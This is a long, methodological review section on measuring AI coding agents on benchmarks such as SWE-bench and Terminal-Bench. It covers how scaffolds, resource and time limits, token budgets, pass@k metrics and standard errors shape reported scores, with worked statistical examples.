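Public leaderboards cover far more pairings of models and scaffolds than any experiment, but the submissions also differ in date, budget and the effort each team put in. Liu and colleagues analysed 134 submissions to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, of which only 61 named a single model in a usable form. Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared with nine scaffolds and resolved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. Among models that appeared with at least two scaffolds, the median range was 15.6 points.

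Those ranges don't isolate the effect of the scaffold. One team submitted the scaffold EPAM AI/Run with Claude 3.5 Sonnet three times and resolved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. The score rose by 23 percentage points under the same scaffold and model names, presumably because the team had improved the scaffold between submissions. Across the five scaffold-model pairings with repeat submissions, the median range was 5.4 percentage points.

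A leaderboard score can also depend on software that nobody outside the team can inspect. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which describes a method for improving scaffolds automatically, reports a 76.4% pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2 with Claude Opus 4.6. ForgeCode was listed at 81.8% with the same model, but the researchers couldn't reproduce that score from ForgeCode's public code, so the difference may come from something other than the published scaffold.

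### Why no fixed correction works

If each scaffold raised or lowered every model's score by the same amount, an analyst could measure that amount once and subtract it. There is an *interaction* when the effect of changing the scaffold depends on the model. The results from Zhao and colleagues contain a large one:

- With Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands resolves 63 tasks and SWE-agent 22, so OpenHands leads by 41.
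- With GLM-4.7-Flash, OpenHands resolves 42 and SWE-agent 51, so OpenHands trails by 9.

The interaction is the difference between these two differences:

41 − (−9) = 50 tasks

With 100 tasks, that is 50 percentage points. It would be zero if the choice of scaffold had the same effect on both models.

Adding a fixed number of points to SWE-agent scores doesn't make them comparable with OpenHands scores for both models. Adding 41 points, the difference for Qwen, raises GLM's 51% to 92%, although GLM scored only 42% in OpenHands. Adding the average difference, 16 points, puts Qwen at 38% instead of 63% and GLM at 67% instead of 42%, so both are off by 25 points. Any other fixed correction reduces the error for one model only by increasing it for the other.

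The choice of scaffold also decides which model looks better. Qwen leads GLM by 21 tasks in OpenHands and trails by 29 in SWE-agent.

GLM solved nine more tasks in SWE-agent than in the other scaffold, but this could be chance, because each agent had only one attempt per task. Even if GLM had done equally well in both, the interaction between model and scaffold would still be 41 points, so the case against a fixed correction doesn't require the scaffolds' ranking to reverse.

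Other evidence points the same way. Liu and colleagues tested nine interactions on the SWE-bench leaderboard and found six statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. Their method accounts for chance in which tasks the benchmark contains, but not for changes a team makes between submissions, so this evidence is weaker than a controlled experiment. *ANCHOR* (2026), a test of how agents handle constraints in coding work, reports that GPT-5.4-Mini scored 27.7 points lower with the Cline scaffold than with OpenCode, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 10.5 points higher, but it gives no significance tests for these differences. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) tested five models on a benchmark for general assistants and, according to Liu and Han, also found a significant interaction.

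Some researchers have tried to work out how much of the variation in scores comes from scaffolds and how much from models. The simplest approach treats each score as a sum:

score = base + scaffold effect + model effect

Liu and colleagues fitted this formula to 20 leaderboard pairings of ten scaffolds and seven models. The scaffold effects spanned 37.6 points and the model effects 47.9. The formula accounted for 98.9% of the variation in scores, but this is weak evidence against interactions between scaffold and model. With 16 adjustable numbers (one base, nine scaffold effects and six model effects, each measured against a reference) and only 20 scores to match, the formula would fit almost any data closely.

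*How good is your harness?* applies a statistical method to Terminal-Bench 2.0 and also finds that choosing the best scaffold gains about as much as choosing the best model. On another benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, the model affects the score much more than the scaffold does. According to Liu and Han's summary of the results, five scaffolds with the same model were 4.9 points apart, while 12 models in the same scaffold were 16.8 points apart.

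There is no general figure for the scaffold's share of a score, because it depends on which scaffolds and models are compared. Zhao and colleagues chose three models of a similar class, so changing the model within a scaffold moved the score by 9 to 35 tasks, compared with 28 to 44 for changing the scaffold. Adding a frontier model would probably have made models look more important, and leaving out the weakest scaffolds would have made scaffolds look less important.

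### Why the results disagree

A poor fit between model and scaffold best explains the largest gaps. Of Qwen3-Coder-Next's failures in SWE-agent, 95% were runs that got stuck in a loop or used up their budget, compared with 32% in OpenHands. The model's maker reports scores of 70.6% to 71.3% on SWE-bench Verified across three scaffolds, so the model's 22% score in SWE-agent is a poor measure of its ability to repair code. Zhao and colleagues lowered some time and step limits during the study because runs were taking too long, which may have hurt this pairing more than others.

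Liu and Han traced a smaller gap to how OpenCode handles responses that reach the length limit. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two scaffolds. When a response reached the limit, Claude Code asked the model to continue, but OpenCode did not. This ended 34 OpenCode trials, 33 of which failed. When Liu and Han raised the limit on 73 tasks where this had happened, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase fits the explanation but could still be chance (p = 0.076).

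Whether to count such failures as an effect of the scaffold depends on what the score is for. The low score is useful to a team that plans to use SWE-agent with Qwen3-Coder-Next, because the team will get those poor results. But it would mislead someone trying to find out how good the model is.

A model can also perform poorly in a scaffold without any obvious fault. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that lasts several simulated days, Kimi K2.7 scored 12 out of 100 in Codex and 70 in OpenCode, even though all 400 Codex attempts finished normally. Zhang and colleagues found that in Codex the model sometimes decided on an action without issuing the tool call, but this happened in fewer than 7% of attempts, and those attempts scored about the same as the rest. The cause of the gap is still unclear.

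A scaffold's age alone doesn't explain how well it scores with new models. SWE-agent, which dates from 2024, is tied for first place among scaffolds running GLM-4.7-Flash. Liu and Han cite an experiment by Ben Sghaier and colleagues in which 35 consecutive releases of one scaffold brought no significant gain with a fixed model, while token use nearly doubled.

Training on a particular scaffold matters for some models. Liu and Han also cite work by Thangarajah and colleagues, in which models fine-tuned on trajectories from one scaffold lost up to 29 points in another, while the original models varied much less. Mistral AI developed Devstral-Small with the makers of OpenHands, and in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues the model scored highest in OpenHands, solving ten more tasks than in the next-best scaffold.

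The choice of scaffold affects frontier models' scores much less. Neither Arjmandi nor METR found an advantage for the scaffold built by the model's maker. On 391 tasks, Liu and Han found that Claude Opus 5.5's pass rate was about 2 percentage points higher in Claude Code than in either of the other two scaffolds, but the difference was not significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

A scaffold built for one company's models may work badly with another's. *kw-bench* (2026), a test of office-type work, found that Claude Code fed PDF pages to the model as images, which suits Claude but filled the context of another company's model. That model also couldn't call Codex's search and editing tools at all because of their format. On coding tasks, however, Liu and Han found no general penalty. Claude Code did about as well as mini-SWE-agent on average, although three of the four models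 came from companies other than Anthropic.

Stronger models may depend less on their scaffolds because they can work around a clumsy tool or an unhelpful prompt. The near-ties mostly involve frontier models, and in the study by Zheng and colleagues the weakest model had by far the largest gap between scaffolds. But in the study by Zhang and colleagues, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was the weakest model on both coding benchmarks and had a much smaller gap than MiniMax M3 and Kimi K2.7. High scores also leave less room for a difference. Opus 5.5 passed 93% to 95% of the larger task set in every scaffold, so a perfect scaffold could have added at most 7 points. A better test would run frontier and small models through the same wide range of scaffolds on tasks that are hard for both, but nobody has done this yet.

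The scaffold's effect also depends on the kind of task. Codex was Kimi K2.7's worst scaffold on the SWE-bench tasks, at 10.6%, but its best on LOCA-Bench, a test of planning with very long contexts, at 54.0%. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks and by less than 2 on the larger set.

Arjmandi's near-tie for Opus 4.8 hides a similar contrast. The model did 9.0 points worse in Anthropic's scaffold than in the neutral one on the 61 repository tasks, and 23.7 points better on the 19 contest tasks. Weighting these by the number of tasks gives the overall difference:

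(61 × −9.0 + 19 × 23.7) / 80 ≈ −1.2 points

A different mix of tasks would have produced a different winner. The contrast is unlikely to be due to chance if this was the only way to divide the tasks (p = 0.003), but Arjmandi chose the division after seeing the results, and no similar contrast appeared with GPT-5.5. Confirming it would take a new experiment.

Small samples can't produce gaps of 40 points, but they make smaller differences hard to interpret. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time, so finding no difference in such a study is weak evidence that none exists. A small study can also report a difference that isn't real. Runta, a company that sells software for running agents, tested 12 scaffold configurations with the model Kimi K3, 30 trials each, and published a ranking from 50.0% to 66.7%. The top configuration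 passed 20 trials and the bottom one 15, which could easily happen if all 12 were equally good.

Even with hundreds of tasks, one run may not be enough to compare scaffolds. When Liu and Han first ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Across both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

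The experiments suggest that switching between current scaffolds usually changes a capable model's pass rate by less than about 5 percentage points, as long as the scaffolds work properly with that model. It isn't safe to assume this for an untested pairing of model and scaffold, and the exceptions can be large.

### Cost

Scaffolds with similar pass rates can use very different amounts of text. Vats and Golev divided all the tokens an agent used, including those spent on failures, by the number of tasks it solved:

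| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: pass rate | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: pass rate | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

On these figures, OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. The ratio is probably too high, because the scaffolds count tokens differently. OpenCode and OpenHands report input tokens, output tokens and tokens the provider had cached from earlier calls. Goose reports only a total. With Qwen, that total is about 13,500 tokens per attempt, or 750 for each of its 18 turns.

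That is implausibly low for a scaffold that resends its instructions and the history at every turn. Liu and Han found that the instructions and tool definitions alone took up 800 tokens per call in mini-SWE-agent, 7,000 in OpenCode and 16,600 in Claude Code. Goose's total probably leaves out much of the repeated text. Vats and Golev consider the ratio robust because it compares totals, but totals are comparable only if they include the same kinds of tokens. OpenCode and OpenHands, whose counts are more alike, differ by a factor of 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

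Arjmandi made a mistake of this kind and later corrected it. Some software includes stored text in its count of input tokens, and some reports it separately. Arjmandi's program always added stored text to the input count, so it counted that text twice in the neutral scaffold, where the input count already included it. An attempt with 1,000 input tokens, 950 of them read from or written to storage, was recorded as having 1,950.

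In the first version of the paper, the neutral scaffold cost 2.6 times as much per solved task as Anthropic's scaffold and 1.8 times as much as OpenAI's. The corrected figures are 1.3 to 1.6 times and 1.2 times. The comparison for Opus 4.8 is still uncertain because 58 runs ended without recording their token use. Depending on which scaffold the unrecorded spending belongs to, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.3, so it isn't clear which was cheaper.

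Liu and Han avoided some of these problems by counting new, stored and generated text separately and pricing each from one list per model. Cost still depended heavily on the combination of model and scaffold. With GLM-5.3-Flash, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much per attempt as the cheapest, with no detectable gain in passes. With Claude Opus 5.5, the difference in cost was only 8%.

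A scaffold with short instructions can still be expensive to run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps per task, compared with Claude Code's 104. Its history grew with every step, and it used the most tokens of the three scaffolds. The same token count can also lead to very different bills, because DeepSeek charges about 3% of the normal input price for stored text, while the maker of GLM-5.3-Flash charges about 29%.

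Scaffolds with similar success rates can still differ enough in cost to matter to a buyer. Zheng and colleagues found that, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Hermes Agent resolved an average of 286 of the 350 tasks for $36, while ZeroClaw resolved 266 for $99.

Tokens per solved task also depends on two quantities, the tokens used per attempt and the share of attempts that succeed. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Next used 87.8 million tokens per solved task in SWE-agent and 15.6 million in OpenHands, a ratio of 5.6. It used about 19 million and 10 million tokens per attempt, a ratio of about 2. The rest of the difference arises because the model solved fewer tasks in SWE-agent.

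A few runs can account for most of the tokens an agent uses. Zhang and colleagues found that when Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran in Pi on the SWE-bench tasks, the most expensive 5% of runs used about 83% of the tokens. A test of a few dozen runs might include several of these expensive runs or none, so its average cost could be far from the average a user would pay per run over time.

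## Machines, time limits and repeated attempts

The same agent can score differently on the same tasks if it runs on a larger machine, works for longer or gets more attempts. Leaderboards usually rank agents by pass rate alone, as *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (2026) points out, so a higher score may reflect only a larger budget.

### Memory limits

Container software has two memory settings. The *guaranteed allocation* is the amount it reserves for a container, and the *kill limit* is the amount at which it shuts the container down. Suppose a task specifies 2 GB, and the agent's test run briefly needs 2.2 GB. If both settings are 2 GB, the software kills the container and the trial fails, even if the agent was about to succeed. If the kill limit is 6 GB, the container keeps running.

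Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, describes this problem on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The benchmark specifies memory and processors for each task, and Anthropic had used each figure as both the container's guaranteed allocation and the limit above which it was killed. Up to 6% of tasks failed because of container errors, and the scores didn't match the official leaderboard, whose sandbox provider lets containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

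Anthropic then ran one Claude model in one scaffold under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit. It reports these results for three of them:

| Kill limit | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from the strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the specification | 5.8% | |
| Three times the specification | 2.1% | Not significant (p = 0.40) |
| None | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

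Raising resources to as much as three times the specification mainly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the trials that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the crash rate fell by another 1.6 points, while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every trial that no longer crashed had passed, that would explain less than half of the gain. The rest came from agents solving tasks in ways that the tighter limits had ruled out.

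The benchmark's `bn-fit-modify` task, for example, involves fitting a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some AI models begin by installing the usual Python packages for data science. This works with generous limits, but with tight ones the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has started writing the solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which takes much less memory. Tightening the limits therefore favours models that use resources sparingly over those that make good use of heavy tools, and loosening them does the reverse.

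The effect went in the same direction with other Anthropic models, though its size varied. Anthropic hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Across 227 tasks with ten attempts each, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory than with the baseline amount.

Extra hardware helps only if the agent uses it. In the original MLE-bench experiments, GPT-4o won medals in 9.1% of attempts with no GPU, 8.7% with the standard single GPU and 10.2% with two. These differences are small enough to be due to chance. Chan and colleagues read several logs from the two-GPU runs and found no attempt by the agent to use the second GPU.

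### Choosing the limits

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both the resources guaranteed to each task and the limit at which it is killed, and keep the two close enough that scores at each level differ only by noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggests a kill limit of three times the specified resources. Some effect remains, since scores still varied by almost 2 points across the moderate settings.

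The repairs in Terminal-Bench 2.1 followed a different rule. Where a limit was too tight, Buchanan and colleagues raised it to at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the verifier needed. This ensures that a correct solution can run, but an agent that has to explore may need much more than a reference solution that goes straight to the answer.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with plenty of time, memory and processing power, then looked for lower settings that didn't affect the scores. With the eight-hour limit, frontier models now rarely or never run out of time.

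Published scores for the older versions may come from runs with different limits. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing the memory and time limits from Terminal-Bench 2 raised pass rates by roughly 5–10%. Most companies publish scores from runs with the limits, but the published Qwen scores come from runs without them, so comparing a Qwen score with another company's favours Qwen.

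### Time limits

On MLE-bench, the agent PiEvolve won medals in 52.0% of attempts with 12 hours per competition and 61.3% with 24. Both standard errors were under one point, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. MLEvolve, which also runs mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, reached the same 61.3% on the leaderboard with only 12 hours. Comparing the two 61.3% scores without their time limits would hide MLEvolve's lead of more than 9 points at 12 hours.

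Time limits also account for part of the gap between scaffolds. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, more than half of the failed trials ended at the time limit. The share was 68% for Claude Code and 18% for Gemini CLI, although the two scaffolds ran different models. Buchanan and colleagues reran some agents with up to 32 times the normal limit. At the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, a simple scaffold that serves as the benchmark's baseline. Most of this gap disappeared with the longer limit, and for GPT-5.4 mini it shrank from 30 points to 5. Terminus-2's lower scores at the normal limit were therefore mostly due to slower work, not an inability to solve the tasks.

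An agent's speed depends partly on things its developers don't control. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured the effect. Running an evaluation at different times on several days would average out some of this variation.

### Work left at the deadline

When an agent runs out of time, the evaluator can grade the work it has done so far or count the trial as a failure. Arjmandi's comparison of scaffolds limited each run to 20 minutes. The original plan was to count runs cancelled at the limit as failures, but the grader checked whatever patch was there, and 22 of the 81 cancelled runs had a patch that passed.

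This choice affects the comparison between scaffolds. With Claude Opus 4.8, the neutral scaffold reached the time limit in 32 of 160 runs, and 11 of those patches passed. Anthropic's own scaffold reached it once, and that patch failed. If timeouts had counted as failures, the neutral scaffold would have fallen from 50.0% to 43.1%, and Anthropic's would have led by almost 6 points instead of nearly tying.

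Other evaluators differ on this point too:

- Terminal-Bench grades the state of the container after a timeout, and in the trials analysed by Buchanan and colleagues, 11.8% of timed-out trials passed.
- SWE-agent has a spending limit for each task and automatically submits the existing edits when a run exceeds it.
- *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades* (2026) stops SWE-bench runs after two hours and counts them as unresolved.
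- *TML-Bench* (2026), a set of machine-learning tasks with limits of 4, 10 and 20 minutes, records a timeout even if the agent has already saved a submission.

A benchmark can grade an agent's unfinished work to test whether the agent had found a solution, or count it as a failure to test whether the agent could finish the job unaided. The second test matters more to a user who has to wait for the job to be done.

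### Reasoning effort and token caps

Many models have a *reasoning effort* setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts. In *GameASG-Bench* (2026), a test of game development, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran in Claude Code at three settings:

| Effort | Tasks passed | Average reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 of 47 | 37,699 |
| High | 19 of 47 | 138,232 |
| Maximum | 18 of 47 | 189,210 |

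Raising the reasoning effort from low to high more than doubled the number of tasks the agent passed. At maximum effort, it passed one fewer task but more of the individual checks. The one-task drop is too small to show that the extra reasoning did harm, and the higher number of checks passed makes harm less likely.

*From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 at five effort levels on a business-software task. The model got full marks every time, so more effort could not raise its score, but the cost rose from $1.00 at the lowest level to $4.79 at the highest. A harder task might have shown some benefit from the extra spending.

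Evaluators may also cap the number of tokens in a single response or a whole trial. In its Terminal-Bench 4.0 leaderboard run, Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. It sometimes exceeded the maximum response length. The maintainers had not turned on a setting that allows responses of up to 128,000 tokens, which might have prevented some of these errors.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) varied the token budget and found that larger budgets substantially raised scores on several benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench. It also found that as models advance, a fixed budget increasingly understates what they can do, which matters most for safety tests.

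Two other papers found limits to what extra tokens can do. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), success on coding tasks rose with token use at first, then levelled off or fell. This is weaker evidence, because the runs came from different agents, and a stuck agent tends to use more tokens. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which asks agents to turn their models' abilities into cheap, reusable programs, gave each run 5 million tokens, and many runs used them all. Even when the researchers stopped enforcing the cap, most agents fell short of what their models could do by answering directly. One agent mistook a job with millions of items for one with only 49, and stopped with nearly 4.95 million tokens left.

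### One success or all successes

An agent that attempts a task several times may pass on some attempts and fail on others. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If an agent has run a task n times and succeeded c times, the standard estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The formulas consider every possible group of k trials from the n that took place. The first gives the share of groups with at least one success, and the second gives the share in which every trial succeeded.

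Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 10 trials, and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three trials from ten. The four failures can form 4 groups with no success, and the six successes can form 20 groups with no failure:

pass@3 = 1 − 4/120 = 96.7%

pass^3 = 20/120 = 16.7%

The ordinary pass rate, 60%, is the same as pass@1. All three figures describe the same ten trials, so a table that mixes them can make one of two equally good agents look far better than the other.

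*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) also gives a simpler version of the second formula, (c/n)^k, which yields 0.6³ = 21.6% here. This version overestimates pass^k on average, so two papers using different formulas could report different values for the same trials.

For a whole benchmark, the evaluator calculates these figures for each task and averages them. The average pass rate isn't enough to work them out. Two invented agents, both with a pass rate of 60%, show why:

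| Agent | pass@1 | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a 60% chance on every task | 60% | 93.6% | 21.6% |
| Always passes 60% of tasks and never passes the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A coding agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on another. On the 45 SWE-bench tasks used by Zhang and colleagues, MiniMax M3 in OpenCode had an average pass rate of 62.8%, but it solved 82.2% of the tasks in at least one of four attempts. *SWE Atlas* reports that pass@3 scores, which count a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, are two to three times as high as pass^3 scores, which require all three to succeed. Pass^k matters more than pass@k to a team that wants to run an agent without checking its work.

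Both estimates become unreliable when k is close to n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, for which pass^8 is only 2.2%. But if the agent's true success rate were exactly 80%, the chance of eight successes in a row would be 16.8%. Ten trials are too few to tell which of the two figures is closer to the truth. Similarly, a task with no successes gets a pass@k of zero, but *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) notes that this doesn't mean the agent could never solve it.

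### Choosing one attempt to submit

A pass@k score is useful in practice only if somebody can tell which attempt succeeded. Hidden tests show this on a benchmark, but a programmer with a new bug has no such tests and may have to read every patch.

Some scaffolds make several attempts and choose one to submit without seeing the hidden tests. The benchmark grades only that submission, so the result is an ordinary pass rate, even though the agent used compute on every attempt. Agentless generated 40 patches for each SWE-bench Lite task. At least one patch was correct on 42% of tasks, which is like a pass@40 score. The patch it submitted was correct on 32%, and only this figure is comparable with another agent's pass rate.

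An agent may also produce several versions of its work within one run. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) looked at runs in which the agent changed its patch after passing its own tests and never passed them again. Submitting the last version that had passed, instead of the final one, raised the share of tasks resolved by only 0.3 percentage points. A patch that passes the agent's own tests can still fail the hidden ones.

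If the evaluator tells the agent whether a submission was correct and lets it try again, the score is closer to pass@k. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* used this feedback in some of its tests. Such scores should not appear beside those of agents that submitted without feedback.

In the early MLE-bench results from 2024, repeated attempts raised o1-preview's score from 16.9% with one attempt per competition to 34.1% at pass@8. GPT-4o scored 17.0% at pass@6, about the same as the stronger o1-preview with one attempt.

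Chan and colleagues also gave GPT-4o a single 100-hour attempt and graded its best program every hour. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours and gained more slowly after that, ending at 11.8%. Six separate 24-hour attempts, 144 hours in total, gave a pass@6 of 17.0%. This doesn't prove that starting again is better than continuing, because pass@6 counts a medal from any of the six attempts, while in the 100-hour attempt AIDE had to choose its own best program. It sometimes chose badly, which lowered the number of medals.

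### Scores at every budget

The ranking of two agents can depend on the budget, so evaluators should report success as a curve showing the share of tasks solved at each amount of time, tokens or money. The curve rises early if an agent is efficient and ends high if the agent can solve many tasks with enough resources. Buchanan and colleagues drew such curves for six agents, counting a task as solved if at least one trial succeeded. GLM 5.1 in Claude Code solved a large share of tasks with a much smaller budget than the others. GPT-5.4 also ended with a large share solved but needed more tokens. It finished ahead of GLM 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 but behind it on the repaired version.

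A curve of success against deadline is meaningful only if the machine and price list are stated. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends plotting this curve for a declared computing limit and set of hardware. It also recommends reporting the dollar cost per attempt and per success, because different models' tokens aren't comparable.

The simplest way to get a curve is to run the benchmark again at each time limit, but this takes more GPU time than grading one long run at several points. On MLE-bench, separate runs at 6, 12 and 24 hours take up to 3,150 GPU-hours for one seed. A single 24-hour run graded at all three points takes up to 1,800, the same as a normal evaluation. Extending the curve to 100 hours takes up to 7,500 GPU-hours, or about $11,000 at $1.50 an hour, excluding model fees. Buchanan and colleagues tested longer limits on only some of their agents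 because of the cost.

Grading one run at several points is a fair substitute for separate runs with shorter limits only if the agent would have done the same work under those limits. An agent that knows it has 24 hours may spend the first 12 on experiments and leave its submission until later, so its result at 12 hours would understate what it could do with a 12-hour limit. This problem doesn't arise if the evaluator doesn't tell the agent the limit and the scaffold doesn't adapt to it.

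Yang and colleagues used this approach on about 6,000 SWE-bench Verified runs. They replayed the recorded commands without calling the model again and ran the hidden tests on each version of the patch. The final replayed or saved patch matched the original in all but three of the 4,012 runs they checked, although this doesn't guarantee that every earlier version matched too.

In the recordings, 42% of Qwen3.6-27B's cost in mini-SWE-agent and 66% in SWE-agent came after the model had first passed its own tests. In mini-SWE-agent, it usually submitted the patch it already had at that point. Stopping once the same patch had passed twice saved 23% of the cost and lowered the share of tasks resolved by 1.0 percentage point, but the experiment couldn't rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

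An evaluator who lacks the resources to measure a full curve can still publish the limits and the share of trials that reached them, which requires no extra runs. If 2% of trials ran out of time, a longer limit could add at most about 2 points to the score, assuming the other trials' results stayed the same. If half of the trials ran out of time, the score may depend more on the time limit than on the agent.

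## When a difference between two scores means something

A 2-point difference between two agents run under the same limits may be due entirely to chance. The same agent can get a different score when it runs again, and it would also have scored differently if the benchmark's builders had happened to collect other tasks.

### Running the same agent again

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models in two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 trials. Each agent ran ten times at its usual settings and ten times at temperature 0, where the model should always choose its most likely next token. The best and worst of ten identical runs were between 2.2 and 6.0 points apart. Temperature 0 didn't remove the variation, because rounding errors and the way servers group requests can still change which token the model chooses.

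A difference of one token can change whether an agent passes a trial. On a Django task at temperature 0, two runs of Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens and then diverged. One run searched only the file it expected to need, inserted the new code in the wrong place and failed. The other searched the whole folder, studied the code more carefully and passed.

### The standard error of a pass rate

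No rerun can reveal how much a score depends on the choice of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, estimates this by treating a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a much larger collection of possible tasks. The *standard error* (SE) is the typical distance between the measured pass rate and the rate on that whole collection. For n tasks with one trial each and a pass rate of p,

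SE = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

- With 500 tasks and a pass rate of 79%, it is √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500), or 1.8 points.
- With 50 tasks and a pass rate of 50%, it is √(0.50 × 0.50 / 50), or 7.1 points.

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. The true rate could therefore be anywhere from about 75% to 83% for the first score, and from 36% to 64% for the second.

When each task has one trial, the formula covers chance from both the choice of tasks and the variation between runs. The two variances (squared standard errors) add up to the total, so an evaluator who knows one can subtract it from the total to get the other. Devstral-2, in the simpler of the two scaffolds that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, averaged 63.5%, and its score typically varied by 1.1 points from run to run. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.15 points, so the choice of tasks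 contributes √(2.15² − 1.1²), or about 1.9 points. Averaging ten runs reduces the run-to-run part to 0.3 points, but the total only falls to 1.9.

Applying the formula to those ten runs as if they were 5,000 independent trials gives 0.7 points. That is too small for predicting the score on other tasks, where the correct figure is 1.9, and too large for predicting the average of another ten runs on the same tasks, where it is 0.3. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, found errors of about a factor of two in both directions with 16 models and five runs. They also calculated that even unlimited reruns would narrow the typical model's confidence interval by only 14%. The models they tested wrote each program in a single response, so the figure for agents may differ.

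The simple formula can also understate the standard error when tasks come in related groups. Verified has 231 Django tasks, and an agent that suits Django will tend to do well on many of them. Miller gives a correction for this, which tripled the standard error on a reading test where many questions shared a passage. The standard error of 1.8 points for Verified is probably too low because it doesn't include a similar correction for tasks from the same repository.

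### What MLE-bench's plus-or-minus figure covers

Disarray's medal rate on MLE-bench Lite appears on the leaderboard as 90.91 ± 0.00. Chan and colleagues define the figure after the ± as one standard error of the mean over at least three seeds. It is zero here because Disarray won medals in 20 of the 22 competitions in each of its three seeds. The standard error covers only the variation between runs on the same competitions, so a value of zero doesn't mean that the medal rate was measured without error.

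The standard error from the choice of competitions is √(0.909 × 0.091 / 22), or about 6 points. It would be somewhat smaller if the two missed competitions differed between seeds. The usual interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score would extend past 100%, but the Wilson interval runs from about 72% to 97%.

Three seeds are also too few to show that an agent's results never vary, since three totals can match by chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that task-by-task results give a much more precise estimate of run-to-run variation than totals do. It also criticises the confidence intervals in the Terminal-Bench paper for covering only run-to-run variation.

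### These tasks or other tasks

The choice of tasks matters when a claim extends beyond the tasks tested. PiEvolve's medal rate rose from 52.0% to 61.3% when its time limit doubled. The variation between seeds is enough to judge whether the extra time helped on these 75 competitions, but predicting a similar gain on others also requires allowing for which competitions were chosen.

Most people who read a coding benchmark want to know how an agent will do on code outside it. Sometimes, though, only the tasks in the test matter. Wang gives the examples of a list of important open problems and a driving test with published questions. The same is true for a company that wants to automate 50 particular jobs.

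*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of error for a benchmark of 100 new tasks written by engineers. Each agent attempted every task five times and could earn partial credit. The table gives the 95% margins for four of the seven models.

| Model | Score | Margin for the choice of tasks | Margin for reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | ±4.7 | ±1.9 |
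| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | ±5.5 | ±1.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | ±3.7 | ±0.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | ±4.3 | ±1.5 |

If a leaderboard printed only the last column, these scores would look two to ten times as precise as they are for predicting performance on similar tasks. Even the wider margins are valid only if the benchmark is a fair sample of those tasks. If it draws on a dozen Python projects and the reader works in another language, no formula can correct for the difference.

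### Comparing two agents on the same tasks

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) recommends computing a confidence interval for the difference between two scores. It warns against the common practice of checking whether the scores' separate intervals overlap and, if they do, concluding that the difference could be chance. In the table above, Fable 5.1's interval starts at 42.8% and Gemini's ends at 44.3%, so they overlap, but the interval for their difference runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, which excludes zero.

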